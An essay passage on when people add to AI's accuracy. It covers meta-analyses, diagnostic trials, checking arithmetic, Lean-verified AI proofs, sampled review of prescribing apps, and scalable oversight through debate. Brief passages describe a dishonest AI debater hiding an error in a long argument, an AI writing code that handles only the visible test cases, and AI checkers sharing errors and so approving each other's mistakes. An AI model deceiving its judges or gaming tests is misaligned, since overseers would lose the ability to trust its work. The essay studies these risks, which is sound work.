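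Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people gained most over working alone when the AI was stronger than they were, which happened mainly in tasks that involved choosing among options. Results were better on both comparisons when people and AI did different parts of the job. People also gained more over working alone when the AI explained its output, and crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) gained less than other participants. These are only correlations, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

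### Birds and hotel reviews

In a similar analysis two years earlier, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the same researchers pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, all of which had also tested the AI alone (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). The average was again a loss, with a g of −0.23. The combination beat both people and the AI when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

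One set of experiments in the 2024 analysis shows the contrast. The experiments used the same design, the same participant pool and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, including identifying birds in pictures and spotting fake hotel reviews.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

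If the people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, a pair that always went with whichever of them was right would correctly judge 95% of the birds (1 − 0.19 × 0.27) and 88% of the reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27). The bird spotters came fairly close to that score, while the people reading reviews would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. On reviews, where people alone did barely better than chance, they had little basis for overruling the AI. The experiments did not test this hypothesis, but if it is right, it supports part of the validation tether, because internalised competence would help people choose between their own answer and the AI's as well as find answers themselves.

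Margondai and colleagues caution that most of the 2024 experiments used simple classifiers and predate the leading language models. The 2026 analysis partly addresses this concern, because it found the same overall pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies, all on generative AI. Stronger AI may make synergy harder to find, since people outperform it on fewer tasks.

How people and AI share the work may matter as much as how good they are at it. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after hearing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments assigned each partner a separate part of the job in advance. Creative tasks, such as writing or designing something, had a g of 0.19, compared with −0.27 for decisions, though the creative gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative tasks suit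 a partnership because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI.

### Who is right when they disagree?

Suppose a doctor makes a diagnosis, sees the AI's diagnosis and then decides. If the two diagnoses agree, the doctor keeps the shared answer, so the final score can differ from the AI's only where the doctor overrules the AI. The final score is therefore the AI's score plus the number of cases where the doctor was right to overrule it, minus the number where the doctor was wrong to.

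Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) turned this into a general condition in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* If the AI is more accurate than the person, synergy requires the person to be right more often than wrong when overruling it. They then looked at seven studies in which doctors diagnosed each case alone before seeing the AI's answer.

| What the doctors judged | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Overruled the AI correctly | Overruled the AI wrongly |
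|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Possible bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

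In the last three studies, where the doctors were about equal to the AI or better, the two together did better than either alone. In the other four, the AI was stronger and the doctors lowered its score, even though they were specialists and other clinicians working in their own field.

Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can discourage doctors from stepping in. In their data, though, doctors in the four studies without synergy stepped in too often and took too little advice. Doctors who started with the right diagnosis and then saw a wrong one from the AI kept their own in 85% to 91% of cases, while those who started with the wrong diagnosis and saw the right one switched in only 16% to 41%. Participants in Vicente and Matute's experiments, by contrast, took too much advice. Committing to an answer first may have made the doctors reluctant to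 change it. The researchers also simulated the AI in five of the seven studies, including all four without synergy, so the doctors had no long experience with a real system to help them judge how much to trust it.

People can also misjudge advice by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a blood test result multiplies the odds of a disease by four. The doctor takes this into account and then sees that the AI also flags the disease. If the AI's output is based only on the same blood test, it adds no new evidence. A doctor who treats it as separate evidence multiplies the odds by four again and ends up far too confident.

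*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models people who make this mistake. When the person and the AI have mostly different information, even an imperfect user gains from the AI's advice. When their information overlaps moderately, a weak AI makes the person do worse, and only a stronger one helps. When they know nearly the same things, using one or the other alone is always better than combining them. In each case, if the AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better, the AI alone eventually does best.

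The model explains why a general practitioner who has examined the patient may add more than a specialist who reads the same file as the AI. The practitioner may have noticed something that is not in the file. Recognising what is worth noticing still takes skill, but the value of that skill depends on whether it adds information the AI lacks.

### The arithmetic of checking

A person who checks finished work is in a slightly different position from the doctors, because the checker starts from the AI's answer. Whether checking helps depends on four numbers:

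- a is the share of the AI's answers that are right.
- d is the share of its wrong answers that the checker flags.
- f is the share of its right answers that the checker flags by mistake.
- h is the chance that the checker's replacement for a flagged answer is right.

The checker loses some right answers by flagging them and putting wrong ones in their place, and gains some by correcting errors:

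accuracy after checking = a − a·f·(1 − h) + (1 − a)·d·h

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides an example of d and f. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos and then saw an AI system's scores for the same videos. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones that were wrong by at least two points on a five-point scale. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the scores that were correct or nearly so.

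If an AI system gives 1,000 answers and 90% are right, a checker with those rates flags 44 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones. About two thirds of the flagged answers were therefore already right. An expert checker whose replacements are right 90% of the time corrects about 40 errors and introduces 9, which raises accuracy to 93.1%. A checker whose replacements are right only 60% of the time corrects about 26 errors and introduces 36, which lowers accuracy to 89.0%.

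| AI's accuracy | Checker's replacements are right | Accuracy after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% of the time | 93.1% |
| 90% | 60% of the time | 89.0% |
| 99% | 90% of the time | 98.4% |
| 99% | 60% of the time | 95.3% |

An AI system that is right 99% of the time makes ten errors in 1,000 answers. The expert finds about four of them but also mistakenly flags 99 right answers, so even the expert makes the work worse. At these rates, the expert stops helping once the AI is right about 97.5% of the time, and the weaker checker stops helping at about 87%. To improve on the 99% system, the expert would have to flag fewer than 4% of its right answers.

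This is a problem for the strong version of the validation tether, which would have an expert examine every piece of work that matters. When the AI is reliable enough, such an expert can add more errors than they remove if they act on every doubt.

Some of the calculation's assumptions favor the checker. It uses one value of h for all flagged answers, but people who flag a right answer often do so because they believe a wrong one, so their replacements may be worse than usual in those cases. It also keeps d the same as the AI improves, although a better system's errors may be harder to see. Dong and colleagues found that participants caught 55% of the planted errors that were off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two.

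Other assumptions understate the checker's value. Experts who doubt an answer can look something up, ask a colleague or run a test before replacing it, and keep it unless they find a definite mistake. This raises h and reduces the number of right answers replaced. Participants in the EduPanel study were similarly cautious. They revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error, and 17% after seeing a correct score. Many people who spotted an error therefore did nothing about it. The formula also counts all errors as equally bad. If an expert catches a fatal drug interaction but introduces a few harmless wording errors, patients are better off even though the error rate has risen.

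The rates are only illustrative, because they come from a small study of people judging teaching videos. Anyone using the formula for contracts or prescriptions needs to measure all four numbers in that work.

### Consultants who had the right answer within reach

In 2023, before the coding experiment at BCG, another team gave 758 of the firm's consultants realistic assignments of the kind they ordinarily did (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*). One group had no AI, one had GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting.

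About half of the consultants had to plan a new shoe, from the first idea to the press release. The researchers had already found in tests that GPT-4 was good at such tasks. Consultants who used it finished more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated 32% higher on average. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), consultants who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier task without AI improved by 31%, and those in the top half by 11%. So the consultants' own skill made less difference to the result when they had AI.

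The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews with company insiders changed what the figures meant. GPT-4 tended to miss this and reach the wrong conclusion. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction to prompting.

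These results do not fit the pattern of the 2024 meta-analysis, in which the combination did best when people were the stronger partner. The consultants were better than the AI at this task, but using the AI still made their performance worse. One explanation is that the task looked like many others that GPT-4 does well, with no obvious sign that it was different, so the consultants did not realise they needed to rely on their own skill.

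Working with AI also made wrong answers more convincing. Graders who did not know the right brand rated how clear and well argued each recommendation was. They gave higher marks to consultants who had used GPT-4, including those who had chosen the wrong brand. A manager who judged recommendations only on those qualities would have been more likely to approve the mistakes.

### Doctors who went first or second

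Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether a better procedure would help doctors benefit more from AI. In an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, access to GPT-4 had not significantly improved doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 alone scored higher than the doctors who used it. In the new trial, 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own diagnoses with the doctor's, point out where they disagreed and criticise both.

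One group of doctors saw the AI's diagnoses before forming their own and scored 85% on average. The other group answered first, using only ordinary reference sources, and scored 75%, which rose to 82% after they saw the AI's view. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score with AI. Using the AI brought the doctors up to about its level but not above it.

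The benefit came mainly from avoiding very poor answers. When doctors answered first and then saw the AI's view, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

The order of answering also affected the AI's output. When the doctors answered first, all three of their diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI had instructions to ignore the doctor's answer but evidently did not always do so. A doctor who sees such agreement may take it for independent support when the AI has partly repeated the doctor's own answer. This is the double counting in Amin and colleagues' model.

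*AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews several trials of doctors using AI, describes similar results for treatment decisions. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it, but took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. The review also describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when they were shown visual explanations of the advice.

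### Radiologists who read mammograms

The best evidence from actual care, rather than written cases, comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 105,934 Swedish women. In the ordinary group, two radiologists read each woman's X-ray images. In the other group, an AI system assigned each woman's images to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

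Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both kinds of screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but that difference may be due to chance. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found that radiologists called back 2.2% for further tests with AI and 2.0% without it.

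This is strong evidence of augmentation. It also shows a sensible division of labour, because the AI directs the radiologists' attention to the images that need it most. But the trial had no group in which the AI read the images alone, so it cannot show synergy.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* gives some idea of what an AI system can do alone. The system assessed 115,973 cases from five screening services and found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, while the first human reader had found 7.54. It would also have called back more women, 6.5% instead of 5.5%. The women and the screening practices differed from those in Sweden, so subtracting one study's results from the other's would not show what the Swedish radiologists added.

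AI can also change which mistakes radiologists make. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a test with 758 sets of images, half of them from women with cancer. The radiologists judged 562 sets correctly without AI and 610 with it, but the whole improvement came from correctly clearing more healthy women. They found 307 of the 379 cancers without AI and only 284 with it, because they missed 39 that they had found without it and picked up only 16 new ones.

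Whether the radiologists did better with AI therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to call back a healthy woman. In ordinary screening, where very few women have cancer, false alarms affect many more people than they did in this test. Neither an overall accuracy score nor the checking formula shows how missed cancers are weighed against false alarms.

### Do experts find more of the AI's errors?

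The clearest way to find out what expertise adds would be to give experts and novices the same flawed AI output and count the errors each group finds. None of these experiments did this. The small test of chatbots' answers to patients comes close. Physicians rated some chatbots' answers clearly above others and laypeople did not, but the test didn't count the errors each group found.

In Dell'Acqua and colleagues' brand task, consultants who had solved a similar problem without AI were about 11 percentage points more likely to choose the right brand, and those who had joined the firm more recently were about 12 points less likely. This is only indirect evidence that skill helps when the AI is wrong, because the figures combine consultants with and without GPT-4. Experienced consultants may just have been better at analysing brands, and no better at noticing the AI's mistake.

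In Everett and colleagues' trial, years of experience made no significant difference to the scores, but even the least experienced participants were qualified doctors. The 2024 meta-analysis found no clear effect of participant type on synergy. The 2026 analysis found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than others did, but they may also be less motivated, so this does not isolate the effect of expertise.

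One video in the EduPanel study shows that expertise has to be in the relevant subject. The video explained meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The 12 participants knew about teaching, but all of them accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first watched it, and one commented that they did not know enough biology to judge. The AI system detected the mistake. People who are experts in one part of a job may be novices in another, and sometimes the AI can check the part they do not know.

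### Whose mastery is it?

A ship's navigation team could not have fixed the ship's position without the plotter, but the diagnoses in the four studies where the AI was stronger would have been more accurate without the doctors. If a person only lowers the accuracy, it is hard to see how the system's reliability can belong to the person and the AI together. It belongs to the AI and to the engineers and doctors whose work went into it. The same doubt applies to the correspondence chess players who may have been copying their engines.

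But even the AI working alone in these experiments relied on human skill. In Everett and colleagues' trial, it read a written summary of each patient's history, physical examination and laboratory results. Someone had talked to the patient, decided which tests to order and written down what seemed important. Everyone in the trial received the same text, so the results did not count this skill as a human contribution. The AI's 87% score partly reflected the work of the doctors who had prepared the cases. When members of the public had to describe medical problems to a chatbot themselves, they benefited far less from it.

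The combined result can depend on a person's skill even when it doesn't need their final judgement. A clinic might do best with a doctor who examines patients and an AI system that makes the diagnosis from the doctor's notes. The reliability of the whole arrangement would depend on both. The doctor would need enough medical knowledge to ask the right questions, but might do harm by overruling the AI's diagnosis.

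Somebody also has to decide which tasks to give the AI. Using it helped the consultants who planned the shoe but hurt those who chose the wrong brand, though both tasks looked like their normal work. A firm that had measured the AI on each kind of task could have told them when to use it, which would have improved the results even if no consultant ever caught an error.

Average accuracy measures reliability, but system-level mastery also requires adaptation, repair and renewal. Most of these experiments used a fixed set of cases. In the tax office, the clerks added nothing to the accuracy of the returns for two years, and then the rules changed. An accountant might have slightly lowered the office's accuracy in ordinary years by making a few needless corrections, but prevented the two hundred incorrect returns. The office could have avoided most of that small loss in accuracy by asking the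 accountant to watch for changes in the law and examine unusual returns but not routine ones.

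## Can AI work be checked by people who could not have done it?

When an answer is much harder to find than to confirm, people who could never have produced the work can sometimes establish that it is correct. Other checking still takes expertise, as when an accountant who examines only the unusual returns has to know tax law.

### A counterexample that fits in a post

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns rules that move every point in space using polynomials, which are formulas built by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a rule stretches space around each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial rule can send every point back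 to where it started. Famous mathematicians had announced proofs of the conjecture, but all of those proofs contained subtle errors, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*.

Alpöge's counterexample, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces, moves the point (x, y, z) to a new point with these coordinates:

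first = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

second = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

third = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, the Jacobian determinant of a particular polynomial map is −2 everywhere, and ordinary algebra software can confirm that. The map sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0), so it has no inverse. The Jacobian conjecture is that every polynomial map with a nonzero constant determinant has a polynomial inverse, so this example shows it is false. A patient teenager could check most of the argument.

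An answer can be much harder to find than to check. In *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson estimated that one short human proof was hundreds of thousands or millions of times harder to find than to understand. But the checker still has to know what the answer is supposed to settle, and most important results need more than a few lines.

### What a proof checker does

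A single bad step can ruin a long proof, and experts can miss it. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a statement about the limits of quantum computers. They withdrew it after another mathematician found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma, as Aaronson records in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune that language models tend to bridge gaps in proofs with plausible-sounding filler and have no reputation to lose by being wrong.

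Lean, a programming language for mathematics, removes most of this danger. Someone writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean's formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms or earlier results under fixed rules. If a step is missing, the kernel rejects the proof, however convincing the prose version sounds. The check is the same whether a professor, a student or an AI system wrote the steps. Users have to trust the kernel, but it is small enough for other programmers to write their own versions and compare the results.

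Optimisation researchers saw what this changes in November 2026, when OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture is about polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the smallest number of edges that is enough to get from any corner to any other. A cube's diameter is three. Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that the diameter never exceeds the number of faces minus the number of dimensions, which for a cube is 6 − 3 = 3. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a polytope that broke this limit by about 5%. His result left open the polynomial version, which says that a looser limit, given by a single polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions, holds for every polytope.

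The mathematician Kalai, who wrote *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026), ran an open online collaboration on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010 that did not settle it. OpenAI's disproof is 57 pages long. Huiberts, a specialist in the field, had not looked at the proof when writing *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, but believed the result because it had a Lean certificate. Four days after the disproof was released, Kalai reported that a colleague was planning an online seminar to study the proof.

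The specialists accepted the result before they had studied the argument. No expert had to examine the 57 pages for the field to know that the theorem was true, which makes this a clear exception to the strong version of the validation tether.

### Does the formal statement mean what people think?

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file. It can't confirm that the statement is the one people care about. Compare two sentences:

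- There is a polynomial that limits the diameter of every polytope.
- For every polytope, there is a polynomial that limits its diameter.

The first is the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and it is false. The second is true but worthless, because each shape can have its own constant, such as 3 for the cube. An AI system that wrote the second sentence in Lean could prove it in a few lines, and the kernel would accept the proof. Definitions can also be formalized wrongly, so a careful reader might use Lean to check that the formal definition of diameter gives 3 for a cube.

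Physical Superintelligence, a start-up, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in November 2026 with an Anthropic model. According to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), AI models wrote the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the Lean version. Lean accepted the four final theorems with no gaps or added assumptions, and two independent implementations repeated the check. But in its notes, the company leaves it to a human reader to confirm that the Lean statement matches the published conjecture. Lean also did not check the paper's prose, and one theorem relies on another group's result that nobody had put into Lean.

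Reading the statement takes real knowledge, but much less than reading the proof. Someone who understands what the conjecture claims and can read Lean could read the statement without knowing how to prove it. Many more people can do that than could have found the proof.

Much AI mathematics has no such certificate. OpenAI released a large collection of results in October 2026 and warned, according to Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some of those without Lean versions "could have issues". Somebody has to read the arguments for these results. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. According to OpenAI, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

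A certificate also doesn't show whether a theorem matters. The Hirsch conjecture interested people partly because of the simplex method, a standard way of finding the best plan within given limits. In its textbook form, the method moves from corner to corner of a polytope, and the disproof means that this form can't always be fast. Huiberts considers the practical effect small, because real software uses tricks that the textbook form leaves out, and because the smallest polytope in OpenAI's construction apparently has 10^(10^19) dimensions. A manager who knew only that the theorem was true might have abandoned software that worked well.

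### Correct but not understood

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can now solve major open problems but argue that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of progress because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually put in textbooks. If AI produces true statements faster than people can absorb them, the ideas behind them may not spread.

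In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a result from the last century, fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that interpreting what an AI system produces may take many mathematicians working together, and doesn't think this is necessarily bad.

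The comparison is only partly fair. Perhaps nobody held the whole classification in mind, but people wrote and understood each of its parts, as with the 99 physicists and their particle experiment. A Lean-checked proof, however, can enter the literature when nobody has understood any of it. By Buzzard's standard, people understand a result when they could regenerate it from its central idea, and a certificate does not help them do that.

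UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Aaronson does not fully understand the Aaronson-Ambainis proof but considers it correct, and that leading researchers who received it before the announcement have worked through it and explained it. So some people can now try the method on other problems and say which parts would fail under different assumptions.

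That matters for adaptation and renewal. AI systems may do this work too, but the medallists would still object, because they want people to understand mathematics. Someone who only wants true theorems to build on can accept less understanding.

### Letting the result decide

Few jobs involve theorems, but many produce results that people can observe. Suppose a shop owner who can't program asks an AI system for software that works out delivery charges. The owner can enter fifty old orders and compare the software's charges with what customers paid, which requires knowledge of the shop but not of programming. If none of the fifty orders went abroad, though, the software could charge nothing for foreign deliveries and still pass. The check covers only the cases on the list, and an AI system that can see the list can write a program that handles only those cases, so it helps to withhold some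 of them.

Tests also miss qualities they weren't written to check. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), the evaluation group METR gave an AI agent 18 tasks from two open-source software projects. The agent, which used a model from early 2025, passed the projects' automated tests on 38% of them. METR's reviewers judged that none of the passing work was ready to merge without changes, often because it lacked documentation or further tests. Passing showed that the program behaved correctly in the tested cases, but the reviewers also wanted other people to be able to maintain it. Newer models do far better on such tasks, but passing the tests still doesn't show that the code is maintainable.

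In natural science, experiments can test an AI's ideas. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that science suits AI partly because "nature is honest", meaning that the physical world doesn't try to deceive the experimenter. King describes Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised its estimates. An onlooker could see a prediction fail without knowing how Adam had made it. Choosing an experiment that would expose a wrong idea takes skill, but Adam shows that a machine can have some of that skill.

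Results help much less when they come late or when nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. In January 2026 Medicare, the American public health insurance mainly for older people, began requiring advance approval for 41 services in six states and encouraged the use of AI in deciding whether to grant it. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the first six months, compared with other states, steroid injections in the spine fell by 15% and the other services by 19.5%.

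Someone who wanted less spending could call that a success by the summer. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said the key question was still open: whether the care that patients didn't receive was wasteful or necessary. Years of data on pain, disability and later operations might answer it for the group, but there may never be an answer for one patient whose request was refused, because nobody can observe how that patient would have done with the injection. A reviewer could make such decisions for a whole career and learn little about which were wrong.

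### Checking a sample in Utah

When experts can't read everything, they can check all of a system's early work and then less and less of it as its track record grows. Utah is trying this with an app from Nolla Health, which has prescribed acne creams and gels to patients without a doctor's visit since October 2026. The app scores photographs of the face, takes a medical history and picks from a short list of treatments.

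The checking has three stages. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400, the app prescribes and physicians review each case afterwards. After that, they review a sample of at least 10%, monthly according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), or weekly according to KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*. To move up a stage, the app's prescriptions must agree with the physicians' decisions in at least 95% of cases. It must also miss no "hard stops", meaning patients who should not get the drug at all, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

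How much a perfect record on hard stops proves depends on how many unsuitable patients apply. If one applicant in 20 is unsuitable, the first 100 include about five, and an app that missed 30% of unsuitable patients would still catch all five about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Among 500 patients, about 25 would be unsuitable, and the same app would have roughly one chance in 7,500 of catching them all. The second stage is therefore much stronger evidence than the first. Nolla's chief medical adviser also said that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand (KSL, *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

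Once physicians see only a tenth of the cases, the chance that at least one example of a fault reaches them depends on how often it occurs:

chance of seeing the fault = 1 − 0.9^(number of prescriptions affected)

A mistake that affects one patient has a 10% chance of turning up in the sample, while one that affects 20 has an 88% chance, so sampling catches repeated mistakes much more reliably than isolated ones. This scheme would be reckless for chemotherapy, but it is tolerable for acne creams, because their most likely side effects are redness and dryness and patients can see whether the treatment works. KSL reports that patients check in every week and that those who don't improve go to a clinician.

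Past tests may also be a poor guide to live use. In an earlier Utah pilot, AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. When the pilot launched, the company said its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, according to Fortune. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, in the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. The sample was small and the two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but 91% would not have been enough to advance under the rules for acne.

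All of these figures measure agreement with physicians, who can be wrong too. Physicians may also agree too easily if they see the AI's choice first, as Vicente and Matute's participants did. Utah could test for this by having physicians choose a treatment for some patients before they see the app's choice.

The method lets a few physicians supervise many prescriptions, but they need the same medical knowledge as before. It also assumes that next month's patients will resemble last month's. A similar assumption failed for the tax clerks, who had two excellent years before the rules on home offices changed.

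### Asking another AI

Non-experts can ask an AI system to help them judge answers they can't judge alone. Bowman and colleagues (2022) tried the simplest version of this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants chatted with an AI assistant they knew was unreliable while answering difficult exam questions and questions about long stories they had little time to read. Although they weren't experts on the questions, they did better with the assistant than either they or the assistant did alone, which is an example of synergy. They could ask the assistant to explain itself and notice when its answers were inconsistent.

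In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent is looking for flaws. The judge then has to follow the argument but doesn't have to find the flaws alone. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had people choose between two answers to a question about a story they could not read. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% with no help.

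These judges lacked a text rather than a skill, though, so they could understand the right quotation once a debater produced it. A judge who knows no chemistry may be unable to use even a genuine quotation from a chemistry paper. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges, and their results fit this worry. Debate beat answering directly when the judge was missing a text. The results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable.

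A later study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), asked people with strong prior beliefs to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Those who read a debate were about ten percentage points more accurate than those who heard from a single AI adviser. The gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream views and 5 for sceptics, so debate helped even people who started out with mistaken beliefs.

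A harder problem is that a dishonest debater can hide an error in a long argument. Suppose it defends a false conclusion in 200 steps. Its opponent can tell that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the bad step in the time available, so the opponent appears to the judge to be losing. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed rules under which an honest debater can win without doing much more work than the dishonest one. Their proof assumes stability, which means roughly that the main claim doesn't depend on tiny changes in how likely each step is. The mathematics can't settle whether arguments about law or medicine meet that condition.

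By 2026 researchers were using debate between AI systems in ordinary work. King describes Co-Scientist, in which several AI agents propose biomedical hypotheses, debate them and rank them. Laboratory experiments can then show whether a highly ranked hypothesis was any good. The AI in Everett and colleagues' trial also criticised diagnoses, but qualified doctors judged its criticism, so the trial doesn't show what a layperson would gain from it.

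### Why AI checkers may share errors

One way to check an AI system's work is to use a second AI system. For one mathematical proof, OpenAI instructed its model to divide the work among up to 64 agents, and Scientific American describes such teamwork as a known way to reduce false proofs and invented references. It works well for catching slips, because if one agent drops a minus sign, another probably won't drop the same one.

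Checking one AI system with another works less well for mistakes that come from what the systems have learned. Before the rules on home offices changed, thousands of web pages explained the old ones. Two AI systems that learned from those pages may both apply the old rules, even if different companies built them. The second then approves the first one's mistake, just as two pilots can set their dials to match each other and the card when the card is for the wrong weight.

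Suppose an AI system gets 10% of its answers wrong, and so does the AI system that checks it. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in 1% of cases (0.10 × 0.10). If the checker is wrong about half of the answers that the first system got wrong, both will be wrong in 5% of cases (0.10 × 0.50), so five times as many errors will reach the user as someone who assumed independence would expect. Adding a third system that misses mostly the same errors would hardly lower that rate.

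*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistakes, across more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the roughly 33% expected by chance with three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) adds that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Both findings weaken the hope that better models will solve the problem, because the better models were more alike.

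A different kind of check is more useful than another opinion because it is less likely to repeat a language model's mistakes. Examples include the proof checker Lean, an experiment, a bank balance and the current text of a law. When Vaccaro and colleagues had a model from another company recheck their AI agents' figures, the second model could compare each number with the paper it came from, which is safer than asking it whether the numbers seem right.

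### Where the expertise goes

| Check | Work it suits | What still takes knowledge of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying a short answer directly | Counterexamples, solutions to equations, timetables | Knowing what the answer settles |
| Proof checker | Mathematics, and software with an exact specification | Reading the formal statement and judging whether the result matters |
| Tests | Software and data processing | Thinking of the cases that could go wrong |
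| Outcomes | Games, short-term forecasts, laboratory science | Choosing what to measure and what to compare it with |
| Sampling | Many similar decisions, each with little at stake | Judging the sampled cases and deciding which cases to keep out |
| Assistance or debate | Questions whose evidence the judge can inspect | Supplying reliable sources and noticing errors that the AI systems share |

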